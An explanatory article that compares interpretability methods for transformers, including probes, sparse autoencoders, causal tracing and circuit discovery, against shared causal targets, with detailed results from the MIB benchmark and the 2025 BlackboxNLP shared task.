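# Comparing interpretability methods head to head against shared causal targets

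## What is compared, and what counts as a causal target

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and no person decides what each one does. Researchers have therefore built many tools for looking inside: maps of which parts of an input a network uses, small classifiers trained on its internal states, dictionaries of recurring patterns, and experiments that overwrite one part of the network to see how the output changes.

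The main evidence for most interpretability methods comes from their inventors, who usually tested each method on a network they had picked, with a score that suited it. A head-to-head comparison runs several methods on the same network and scores them all against the same answer, which must be known without using any of those methods. An answer about what causes what is a causal target.

### Inside a transformer

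Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. One part consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights that sum to one across the tokens it can draw on, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it again.

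Both parts add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it. A token's vector at any depth is therefore its starting value plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from one input to one output, whether in the residual stream, a head or an MLP. Unlike the model's trained weights, they change with the input. Attention weights are activations despite their name, since the model computes them afresh for each input.

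### Six kinds of method

Attention analysis starts from the table of attention weights that a head produces, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. The analyst averages these tables over many inputs, and sometimes over heads and layers, and takes a large entry as a sign of a relationship, such as a pronoun referring to a noun or one gene regulating another. The resulting map records exactly where a head drew its information, but whether it explains the model's answer has been disputed since 2019, when Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output from leaving the word out. According to a summary of the debate in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the weights often did not correlate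 with the gradient measure, and one could often find a completely different set of weights that gave the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the weights inside trained text classifiers and found that attention predicts which inputs matter, but only noisily. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that none of this rules attention out as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one.

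A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression. The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from them while the model stays frozen. This gives an accuracy and, if the probe is linear, a direction in activation space. The claim is that the property is decodable at that layer. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the model and probe are trained separately, so a successful probe doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on the property. In one experiment that Belinkov cites, researchers trained models on data where the property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

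A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. Single neurons make poor units of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the SAE is an attempt at better units. It takes activation vectors from one place in the model, collected over a large body of inputs, and learns to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that has many more entries than the vector has numbers. If $h$ is the activation vector, $D$ the dictionary and $z$ the list of feature strengths, the standard version minimises

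$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activating many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The result is a list of unnamed features. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods and found that only SAEs needed this labelling step. The implied claim is that these directions are the units in which the model stores information. This is a strong claim, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating any one dictionary as a valid approximation and not as the true features.

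A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$. The reconstruction term becomes $\lVert \hat{x} - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert_2^2$, where $\hat{x}$ is the transcoder's output. A transcoder therefore describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives this difference as the reason to prefer transcoders for tracing circuits. Each transcoder feature reads along one direction and writes along another, so an analyst can use these directions to calculate how much a feature in an early layer contributes to a feature in a later one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) introduced the technique in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, using language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The output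 is a graph of features whose edges are claimed to be the paths the computation followed.

The graph describes the replacement model, which can behave differently from the original. Barez and colleagues cite an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced every MLP with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. With nothing added to correct the transcoders' errors, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half the prompts.

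Causal tracing works by intervention. Its basic operation is activation patching: the researcher replaces an internal activation with the value it had on another input, lets the rest of the model run on, and measures the change in the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built causal tracing from three runs of the same prompt, for instance one that asks for the city of the Space Needle. The clean run is ordinary. In the corrupted run, random noise on the vectors for "Space Needle" spoils the answer. The restored run is corrupted too, except that one activation, at one layer and one token, gets its clean value back. With $P$ for the probability of "Seattle", the indirect effect of that activation is

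$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} .$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives such an example, in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.5, that activation would have an indirect effect of 0.499. Repeating the restored run for every layer and token ranks these locations by indirect effect. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and that restoring the single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them. MLPs accounted for more of the effect at that token than attention did, with peaks of 6.6 points and 1.6 points respectively.

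Circuit discovery looks for the whole pathway behind one behaviour. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and edges that carry information between them, and searches for a small subgraph that suffices for the behaviour. An early automatic version, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each edge, replacing its activation with one from an altered input, and deletes the edge if the output barely changes. This requires a separate run of the model for each edge. Attribution methods are faster because they estimate each edge's effect. They multiply the difference in the edge's activation between two inputs by the gradient of the output, which scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. To check a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and measure how closely the original behaviour is preserved, which is called the circuit's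 faithfulness. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the behaviour.

### Present, used, true

A researcher who reports finding "the city of the Space Needle" in a language model could mean that one can decode the city from the activations (presence), that the model's answer depends on what is stored there (use), or that the Space Needle is in that city (truth). People easily confuse these claims.

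A model can contain information without using it, as Belinkov warns, and it can also use information that is false. Meng and colleagues, for example, rewrote the weights of a single MLP layer to make a model associate the Space Needle with Paris. After such an edit, an interpretability method that works perfectly should report Paris. That report would describe the model correctly, even though the Space Needle is in Seattle.

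| Method | Output | Can it show presence unaided? | Can it show use unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention analysis | Map of weights between tokens | No | No |
| Probe | Accuracy for one chosen property | Yes, given a baseline | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | List of unnamed features | Yes, if the labels are right | No |
| Transcoder | Graph of features | Yes, if the labels are right | Only in the imitation |
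| Causal tracing | Ranking of layers and tokens | Only that something the answer needs is there | Yes |
| Circuit discovery | Subgraph of components | Only that something the answer needs is there | Yes, once patching confirms it |

The table has no column for truth because none of the methods in it can establish truth. A probe comes closest because it is trained on labels that someone has to supply, but the truth then comes from those labels rather than from the probe.

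The two methods that can show that a model uses a component are also the least specific about what that component represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data all the doctors are men and there are no other men. One neuron drives the choice of the masculine Spanish article. An intervention can prove that the neuron matters, but nobody could tell from such data whether it represents "doctor" or "male", which determines whether the model is biased.

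The attention row applies a stricter standard than much of the field does. Attention maps can suggest hypotheses, some of which may be correct. But a map by itself doesn't show what information moved along a strong connection, or whether anything later in the model depended on that information.

### Where a causal target comes from

A causal target has to be independent of the method under test. If a researcher finds a circuit by patching and then confirms it with the same patches on the same prompts, the confirmation adds little evidence. Comparisons so far have taken their targets from three sources.

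One source of causal targets is intervention in the model itself. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model adding 17 and 25. If the model adds as schoolchildren do, some activation must hold the one carried from 7 + 5. To test whether particular activations hold it, the researcher runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copies those activations into the run on 17 + 25. If they hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. Researchers can choose the activations with a probe, an SAE or any other method, and use the same patch to test whether the choice was right. The weakness of this test is that the model may add in some other way, in which case no activation will pass.

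Another source of causal targets is a mechanism deliberately built into the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use tiny transformers that were never trained. Instead, a compiler called Tracr turns a short program directly into weights. One of these programs outputs, at each position in a string, the share of characters so far that are "x". The compiled model has two layers, and the program doesn't use the attention in the first layer or the MLP in the second, so a method that ranks either of them highly is clearly wrong. However, success on such a model doesn't show that a method will also succeed on a trained network.

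The remaining kind of target, external ground truth, comes from an experiment outside the model. For example, an experimenter switches off a gene in living cells and records which other genes respond. If a model trained on cell data has learned how genes regulate one another, a method that extracts those relationships should recover the genes that responded. Only this kind of target tests whether what a method extracts is true of the world, but the results are harder to interpret because they depend on both the model and the method. A low score alone does not show whether the method is bad or the model, like the one that places the Space Needle in Paris, never learned the correct facts.

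### Genes, cells and single-cell models

A gene is a stretch of DNA. A cell expresses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA measures how strongly the gene is expressed. For many genes, the RNA then serves as the template for a protein. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, and a nerve cell differs from a blood cell because it expresses different ones. Transcription factors control much of this expression. They are proteins that bind to DNA and turn the expression of particular genes up or down. For example, GATA1 turns up haemoglobin genes in developing red blood cells. Transcription factors are themselves products of genes and regulate each other, so regulators and their targets form a gene regulatory network, with an arrow from each regulator to each of its targets.

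Single-cell sequencing measures RNA from each gene in many thousands of individual cells. The measurements show which genes rise and fall together, a pattern called co-expression. Co-expression doesn't show which genes affect which, because two genes under the same regulator will move together even if neither affects the other. Finding causal effects requires an intervention, and CRISPRi is a common way to make one. A short guide molecule steers a disabled version of the cutting protein Cas9 to the start of a chosen gene, where the protein blocks the gene from being copied into RNA. The experimenter then compares the expression of all the other genes in treated and untreated cells. A gene whose expression shifts depends on the silenced one, though perhaps only through other genes.

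Single-cell foundation models are transformers trained on such measurements from millions of cells. They treat a cell as a sentence and its genes as words. scGPT builds each token from a gene's identity and its expression level, and is trained to predict hidden levels from the rest of the cell. Geneformer sorts a cell's genes from most to least expressed, keeping their order but not their levels, and is trained to predict hidden genes. In both models, an attention map is a table with genes along both sides. It looks much like a regulatory network, so people have understandably read it as one.

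### Scoring a ranking with AUROC

Many comparisons, in biology and elsewhere, involve a ranked list of candidates, of which some are real and most are not. A common score for such a list is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real candidate ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

Suppose five genes, P, Q, R, S and T, might respond when an experimenter silences a transcription factor. A method scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the experiment shows that only P and R respond. Pairing each gene that responds with each gene that doesn't gives six pairs. P outranks Q, S and T, and R outranks S and T but not Q, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an average AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A tie counts as half a correct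 pair.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it, so it can be used to compare attention weights with gradient estimates even though their scales differ. But a high AUROC can hide poor results at the top of the ranking. One minus the AUROC is the average share of false items that rank above a true one. With 20 true targets among 10,000 candidates, an AUROC of 0.9 means that about 1,000 false candidates rank above a true target on average, so a biologist who can test only the top fifty may find no true targets.

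An AUROC is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) reports 0.70 for attention maps against gene-perturbation experiments, but simple properties of individual genes reached 0.81 to 0.88.

### Why published scores do not line up

Existing scores for interpretability methods can't simply be collected and ranked, because they can measure different quantities and are hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe, a classifier added to the model, with an accuracy of 87.8 percent. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether that is high or low, since probes extract a good deal even from models with randomised weights. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When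 John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, and they reported that the circuit recovers 87 percent of the full model's performance. That figure is a ratio of two logit differences, the circuit's and the full model's, rather than a percentage of correct guesses. The logit difference is the margin by which the model favours "Mary" over "John" before it converts its scores to probabilities.

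Circuit scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because they depend heavily on how each circuit was tested. Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make, including whether to patch whole components or single edges, whether to replace activations with zeros, averages or activations from another input, and at which tokens to do it. Among seven well-known papers, they found no two that had made the same choices. When they tested Wang and colleagues' circuit edge by edge instead of component by component, the median score rose from near the published 87 percent to well over 100, which means that the margin in favour of the right name was wider in the circuit than in the full model.

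The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they took the percentages first, and some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

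Different families of methods have even less in common. Barez and colleagues note that people use SAEs, circuits and steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction, to steer models, but researchers judge each by a different measure. They judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much behaviour they change. Bhalla and colleagues add that the methods' outputs are in different spaces. Some methods express their explanations in vocabulary tokens, some in a probe's predictions and some in learned features that still need a label. The networks differ as well. Most of the attention debate concerned small text classifiers of an older design, each with a single attention mechanism. Causal tracing became known through work on GPT-2 XL, while Wang and colleagues' circuit comes from GPT-2 small,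 which has less than a tenth of the parameters. Mueller and colleagues call the usual comparisons between new and old methods ad hoc, which seems fair.

Knowing the right answer in advance doesn't help much either, unless everyone agrees on the kind of intervention that defines it. In the compiled model that computes the share of x's, one edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the token positions from that edge, and these are the same for every input. Patching the edge with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test the edge is not in the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros removes the positions and breaks the output, which puts the edge in the circuit. An earlier study used the circuit defined by zeros as the correct answer, but its three discovery algorithms relied on patching from other inputs, and all three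 had imperfect results. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and redefined the correct circuit using patching from other inputs. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly.

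## Targets from interventions in ordinary language models

Mueller and colleagues tried to secure that agreement in advance with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). They fixed the models, prompts, source of replacement activations and scoring metrics, and set up a leaderboard open to anyone. The models are ordinary trained ones, except for one small network with a planted circuit. Nobody knows the ordinary models' mechanisms beforehand, so methods can't be scored against a known mechanism. Instead, a researcher uses a method to pick out parts of a model, the benchmark's software intervenes on those parts or on everything else, and the score depends on what the model does next.

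MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, entrants look for the components and connections that produce a behaviour. In the causal variable localization track, they look for the place in an activation vector where the model holds a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition.

### Tasks, models and counterfactual inputs

Both tracks use the same four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the task for which Wang and colleagues found a circuit, the model has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. The arithmetic task involves adding and subtracting numbers with up to two digits. The multiple-choice task (MCQA) gives the answer in the prompt, for instance by stating that a box is brown and then asking what colour the box is, so the model only has to match the answer to one of four lettered options. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) asks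 grade-school science questions in the same four-option format and has an easy and a hard set. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had not.

The four ordinary models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues paired a model with a task only if it got at least 75 percent of the answers right, since there is little point in searching for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks. GPT-2 is therefore paired only with IOI, while Llama-3.1 is paired with every task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 10,000 training prompts for IOI and 1,000 in each of its two test sets. MCQA has only 110 training prompts and 50 in each test set, so small differences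 between MCQA scores mean little.

Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual input. If John buys the flowers in the original sentence, Mary might buy them in the counterfactual, which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". All replacement activations in the circuit tests come from the counterfactual input. Fixing their source removes one of the choices that made older circuit scores hard to compare.

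### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, the software leaves its edges alone and patches all the others with their counterfactual values, which push the model towards the other answer. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual one, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every edge is patched, then the circuit's faithfulness is

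$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Suppose the margin in favour of "Mary" is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the empty circuit and 3.3 in the circuit. Then $f = (3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8$, so the circuit recovers 80 percent of the margin that the patches removed. A circuit with a margin of 4.7 would score 1.2.

This score applies to a single circuit, but the benchmark is meant to rank methods, and a method can produce circuits of any size. Entrants therefore submit nine circuits for each model and task, ranging from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model. Alternatively, they can submit an importance score for every edge, and the software builds the nine circuits from those scores. Size is the number of edges, and a component that is only partly in the circuit counts in proportion, so keeping a quarter of the dimensions of a component with 40 outgoing edges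 counts as ten edges.

Plotting $f$ against circuit size gives a curve, and MIB has two scores based on it. With $k$ for the share of the model that the circuit keeps,

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk ,$$

which the software approximates by sums. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

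There are two scores because researchers have used "circuit" to mean either the part of the model that makes it good at a task or the smallest part that reproduces the full model's behavior, including its mistakes. The circuits with $f$ of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from the full model, so they do equally well on CMD, but the one with 1.2 does better on CPR. It presumably leaves out components that suppress the right answer. Leaving them out is fine for finding where the ability comes from, but a mistake for predicting what the model will do.

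CPR and CMD are computed on different circuits. One leading method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2. No single curve could produce both, since a curve with an area of 3.20 has to rise far above 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. For CPR, the importance scores keep their signs, so edges that favour the right answer are added first. For CMD, edges are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, so the circuit also includes edges that work strongly against the right answer.

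Random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, rather than 0 and 1, probably because the curve has to end at the full model, where $f$ is 1. If a random circuit recovers nothing at any size up to half the model, and a straight line runs from there to the full model, the area under the curve is exactly 0.25. If that's right, large circuits dominate both scores. Sizes below 1 percent take up a hundredth of the axis, so a method whose smallest circuits recover nothing loses only about 0.01. An excellent CMD is good evidence that the method ranks the edges well overall, but weak evidence that a tiny circuit suffices.

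### Which methods find good circuits

Most of the methods in the circuit track are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based shortcut for patching every edge. Its estimate goes wrong where the output responds nonlinearly to an activation. For example, suppose an output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching would lower the output by 1, but EAP multiplies the change in activation by the gradient at 3, which is zero, so it finds no effect. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient between 0 and 3, which gives one third, and multiplying that by the change of 3 gives the correct effect size of 1. EAP-IG-inputs averages gradients along a path between the model's input vectors for the two prompts, while EAP-IG-activations uses a path between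 the activations themselves.

The CMD scores below come from Arad and colleagues, who reprint the main baselines.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Gemma-2 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | MCQA, Llama-3.1 | ARC (hard), Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
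| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

On CMD, EAP with integrated gradients typically scores between 0.00 and 0.08 across the eleven pairs of model and task, and the exceptions are all in Llama-3.1 on the two question-answering tasks. Plain EAP is nearly as good. Integrated gradients help much more clearly on CPR, where EAP-IG-inputs averages 1.56 and EAP averages 0.93.

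The test favors one of the two EAP versions, which partly explains the gap between their rows. Both versions use the same gradients, but one estimates the effect of patching in averages and the other estimates the effect of patching in counterfactual activations. The test itself patches in counterfactual activations. Mueller and colleagues report that counterfactual patching beats the other common kinds. That is true on this test, but a test that patched in averages might well reverse the order.

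Methods that score whole components instead of edges did much worse on most tasks. On IOI in GPT-2, node attribution patching got a CPR of 0.28, hardly better than a random circuit's 0.25. Integrated gradients raised it to only 0.76, while EAP-IG-inputs got 1.85. This makes sense because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, useful or not. MCQA is a puzzling exception, where the node method with integrated gradients reached 1.87 in Llama-3.1 and EAP-IG-inputs got 1.05, though the test had only 50 questions.

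Information flow routes, the method in the track closest to attention analysis, follows attention patterns through the layers without any intervention. In Edin and colleagues' table, its average CPR is 0.40, compared with 0.27 for random circuits. It scored close to the best methods on arithmetic (0.89) but below random on IOI in Llama-3.1 (0.09). Actually patching every edge was computationally feasible in only three cases. In two of them it scored lower than EAP-IG-inputs, although one might expect it to be the gold standard. The lower scores may be due to patching edges one at a time, which can miss edges that substitute for each other.

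### Interchange interventions

The variable track depends on a small program, called a causal model, that describes how a language model might do a task. For addition, the program adds the last digits, stores whether there is a one to carry, and then adds the first digits and the carry. The track tests whether some part of an activation vector in the language model plays the role of the stored carry.

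The test is an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in both the program and the language model. For example, to test the carry, the experimenter runs the program on the base input, 17 + 25, but sets the carry to zero, its value in the counterfactual input, 30 + 47. The program returns 32, so the language model passes if it also answers 32 after the same swap in the features that supposedly hold the carry. In the other direction, putting the carry from 17 + 25 into 30 + 47 should give 87.

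The features can be raw entries of the vector or coordinates computed from them. An entrant supplies a featurizer $F$, a function that rewrites a vector $h$ in other coordinates, along with its inverse $F^{-1}$ and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. The software computes $F(h)$ for the base and counterfactual inputs, copies the listed coordinates from the counterfactual to the base, applies $F^{-1}$ and resumes the model's run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the model then gives the program's answer.

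This is a demanding test because the swap must transfer only the carry. If it transferred all the model's information about 30 and 47, the answer would be 77. For MCQA, the causal model has two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter that labels it. Suppose the correct answer to the base question is D, the fourth option, and the counterfactual question has options labeled P, Q, R and S, with the second one correct. Swapping the position should change D to B, and swapping the letter should change it to Q. A probe could probably decode both variables from many layers, but a swap is needed to show which one the model uses at those layers.

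Two benchmarks from 2024 preceded MIB. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts turned grammar tests into sentence pairs for swapping features, and compared methods including linear probes on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Of the methods compared, distributed alignment search (DAS) had the largest effect on the models' behaviour. *RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, also required that a swap leave other attributes unchanged. If an experimenter copies the continent from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. MIB includes part of RAVEL as a fifth task in the variable track, with a city's country, continent and language as the variables.

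### Learned directions, plain dimensions and SAE features

DAS is a supervised method. It uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation vector, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the answers that the causal model predicts. Its training objective is therefore almost the same as the test, but on different examples. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) also learns from the predicted answers, but it only learns which coordinates to swap and doesn't rotate the vector. Mueller and colleagues applied DBM to the plain dimensions of the vector, to its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most, found by PCA) and to SAE features. These three versions differ only in the units they choose from, so comparing them is a fair test of whether SAE features are better units. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

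Each entry below gives the average accuracy over layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets, as Arad and colleagues report them.

| Method | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Continent, Gemma-2 | Continent, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 75 (85) | 75 (83) |
| Mask on plain dimensions | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 66 (71) | 68 (80) |
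| Mask on principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 63 (70) | 62 (74) |
| Mask on SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 48 (62) | 53 (62) |

DAS scores highest in nearly every case, often by ten points or more. The main exception is addition in Gemma-2, where DAS does no better at its best layer than swapping the whole vector, and all three masks beat it by eight or nine points. No method does well there, though, and the averages over layers are almost the same for every method.

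Best-layer scores can make a method look better than it is. For the letter of the right answer in MCQA (not in the table), swapping the whole vector in Gemma-2 scores 100 at its best layer, and DAS scores 97. The 100 is not evidence that the whole vector is a good unit. Near the end of the model, the vector probably contains little except the answer, so copying all of it copies the answer. Averaged over layers, the whole vector's score falls to 61, while DAS's falls only to 95.

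SAE features do no better than plain dimensions, and on some variables they do much worse. Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2, where SAE features lead by one point at the best layer (72 against 71) but trail on average. For the position of the answer, the best SAE score is 65 in both models, lower than even the whole vector's score. Mueller and colleagues also describe SAEs as erratic, sometimes close to the best methods and sometimes close to the worst.

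Part of the explanation is that SAEs learn only to reconstruct activations, which does not guarantee a feature for "carry the one". A mask can only select from the features that exist. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further defects: dictionaries leave an unexplained error, split one concept over several features, and let a specific feature replace a general one on some inputs (absorption). Absorption would be especially awkward for a swap. If a dictionary's feature for European cities did not activate on Paris because a separate Paris feature covered it, copying that feature from a prompt about Paris would copy nothing.

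The scoring also does not measure readability, the main advantage claimed for SAEs. Interchange accuracy depends only on the effect of a swap, whether the swap involves three readable features or a thousand unreadable dimensions. A mask over plain dimensions can select any large group that happens to contain the variable. So the result is evidence against the claim that SAE features are the units in which a model stores its variables, but it does not settle whether they are useful for suggesting what those variables might be.

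MIB uses "neurons" to mean the dimensions of any hidden vector, but in most other work they are the entries of the expanded vector inside an MLP, where the nonlinear function is applied. Arora and colleagues compared these MLP neurons with SAE features in Llama-3.1, using circuits for subject-verb agreement. Circuits of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from dimensions of the MLP's output. With RelP, a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which closed the gap with SAEs. Circuit size is a different measure from interchange accuracy, but SAE features again did not outperform units that need no extra training.

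### The 2025 shared task and later entries

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, held a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the variable track.

The strongest CPR scores came from ensembles. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of EAP and its two integrated-gradient versions. They also started edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep, from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Averaging all four sets of scores worked best. On IOI, this gave a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.63. The gain on MCQA was negligible (1.19 compared with 1.16), and the team submitted no results for the two larger models.

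Nikankin and colleagues kept the edge scores but changed how they selected edges. The same edge could score positive on some samples from a task and negative on others, so they resampled the training data many times and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive edges and filled the rest by absolute score, using an optimiser instead of the usual greedy selection. Their CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, but the baselines had already reached 0.01 to 0.03, which left almost no room for improvement. On MCQA in Llama-3.1 their CMD was 0.45, several times worse than plain EAP. A third team scored whole paths from input to output and also had uneven results, with a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

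The gains over the baselines may not be exact. Arad and colleagues report all the circuit scores as results on MIB's private test set, but their baseline CPR figures are identical to those Edin and colleagues give for the public set. The ensemble's scores differ between the two papers. For IOI in GPT-2, it scored 2.23 on the public set, while Arad and colleagues report 2.43. A gain of a few hundredths could easily come from the difference in questions between the two sets.

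In the variable track, Hirlimann and colleagues made DAS non-linear. One version passes the features through a small MLP during training, and a simpler one only applies the tanh function to them. Both did far better than DAS on RAVEL in Llama-3.1. The simpler version raised the average from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. It made almost no difference on the carry (53 against 54). The RAVEL improvements are the largest in the shared task, but they are also the hardest to interpret because, as Arad and colleagues warn, a flexible enough featurizer can find a variable that isn't in the model.

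The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and two later attribution methods could each rank first on the circuit track. One of them, Edin and colleagues' GIM, changes how gradients pass through the model. It corrects for double counting, which occurs because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input $x$. If they are $4x$ and $5x$, and $x$ falls from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180, but the gradient estimate is $3 \times 120 = 360$. GIM therefore halves the gradient at such points. It also holds the model's normalisation factors constant and adjusts for attention weights that compensate for each other. Its average CPR on the public test set is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, and on MCQA in Qwen-2.5 it raised the score from 1.16 to 2.47. On CMD the two methods are about equal. GIM is thus better at separating helpful edges from harmful ones,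 but apparently no better at finding circuits that behave as the model does.

Arora and colleagues, however, found RelP to be the best attribution method on MIB. RelP also freezes the normalisation factors and halves gradients where two quantities multiply, so the two methods probably owe some of their success to the same changes. Both need only one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. These results are real progress on a fixed test, which was hard to demonstrate when every paper had its own score.

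### The hypothesis behind the test

MIB's interventions test claims about the model, not about the world, and a good circuit score supports only a limited claim about the model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks evaluate where a circuit is, while people still do most of the explaining of what its parts do.

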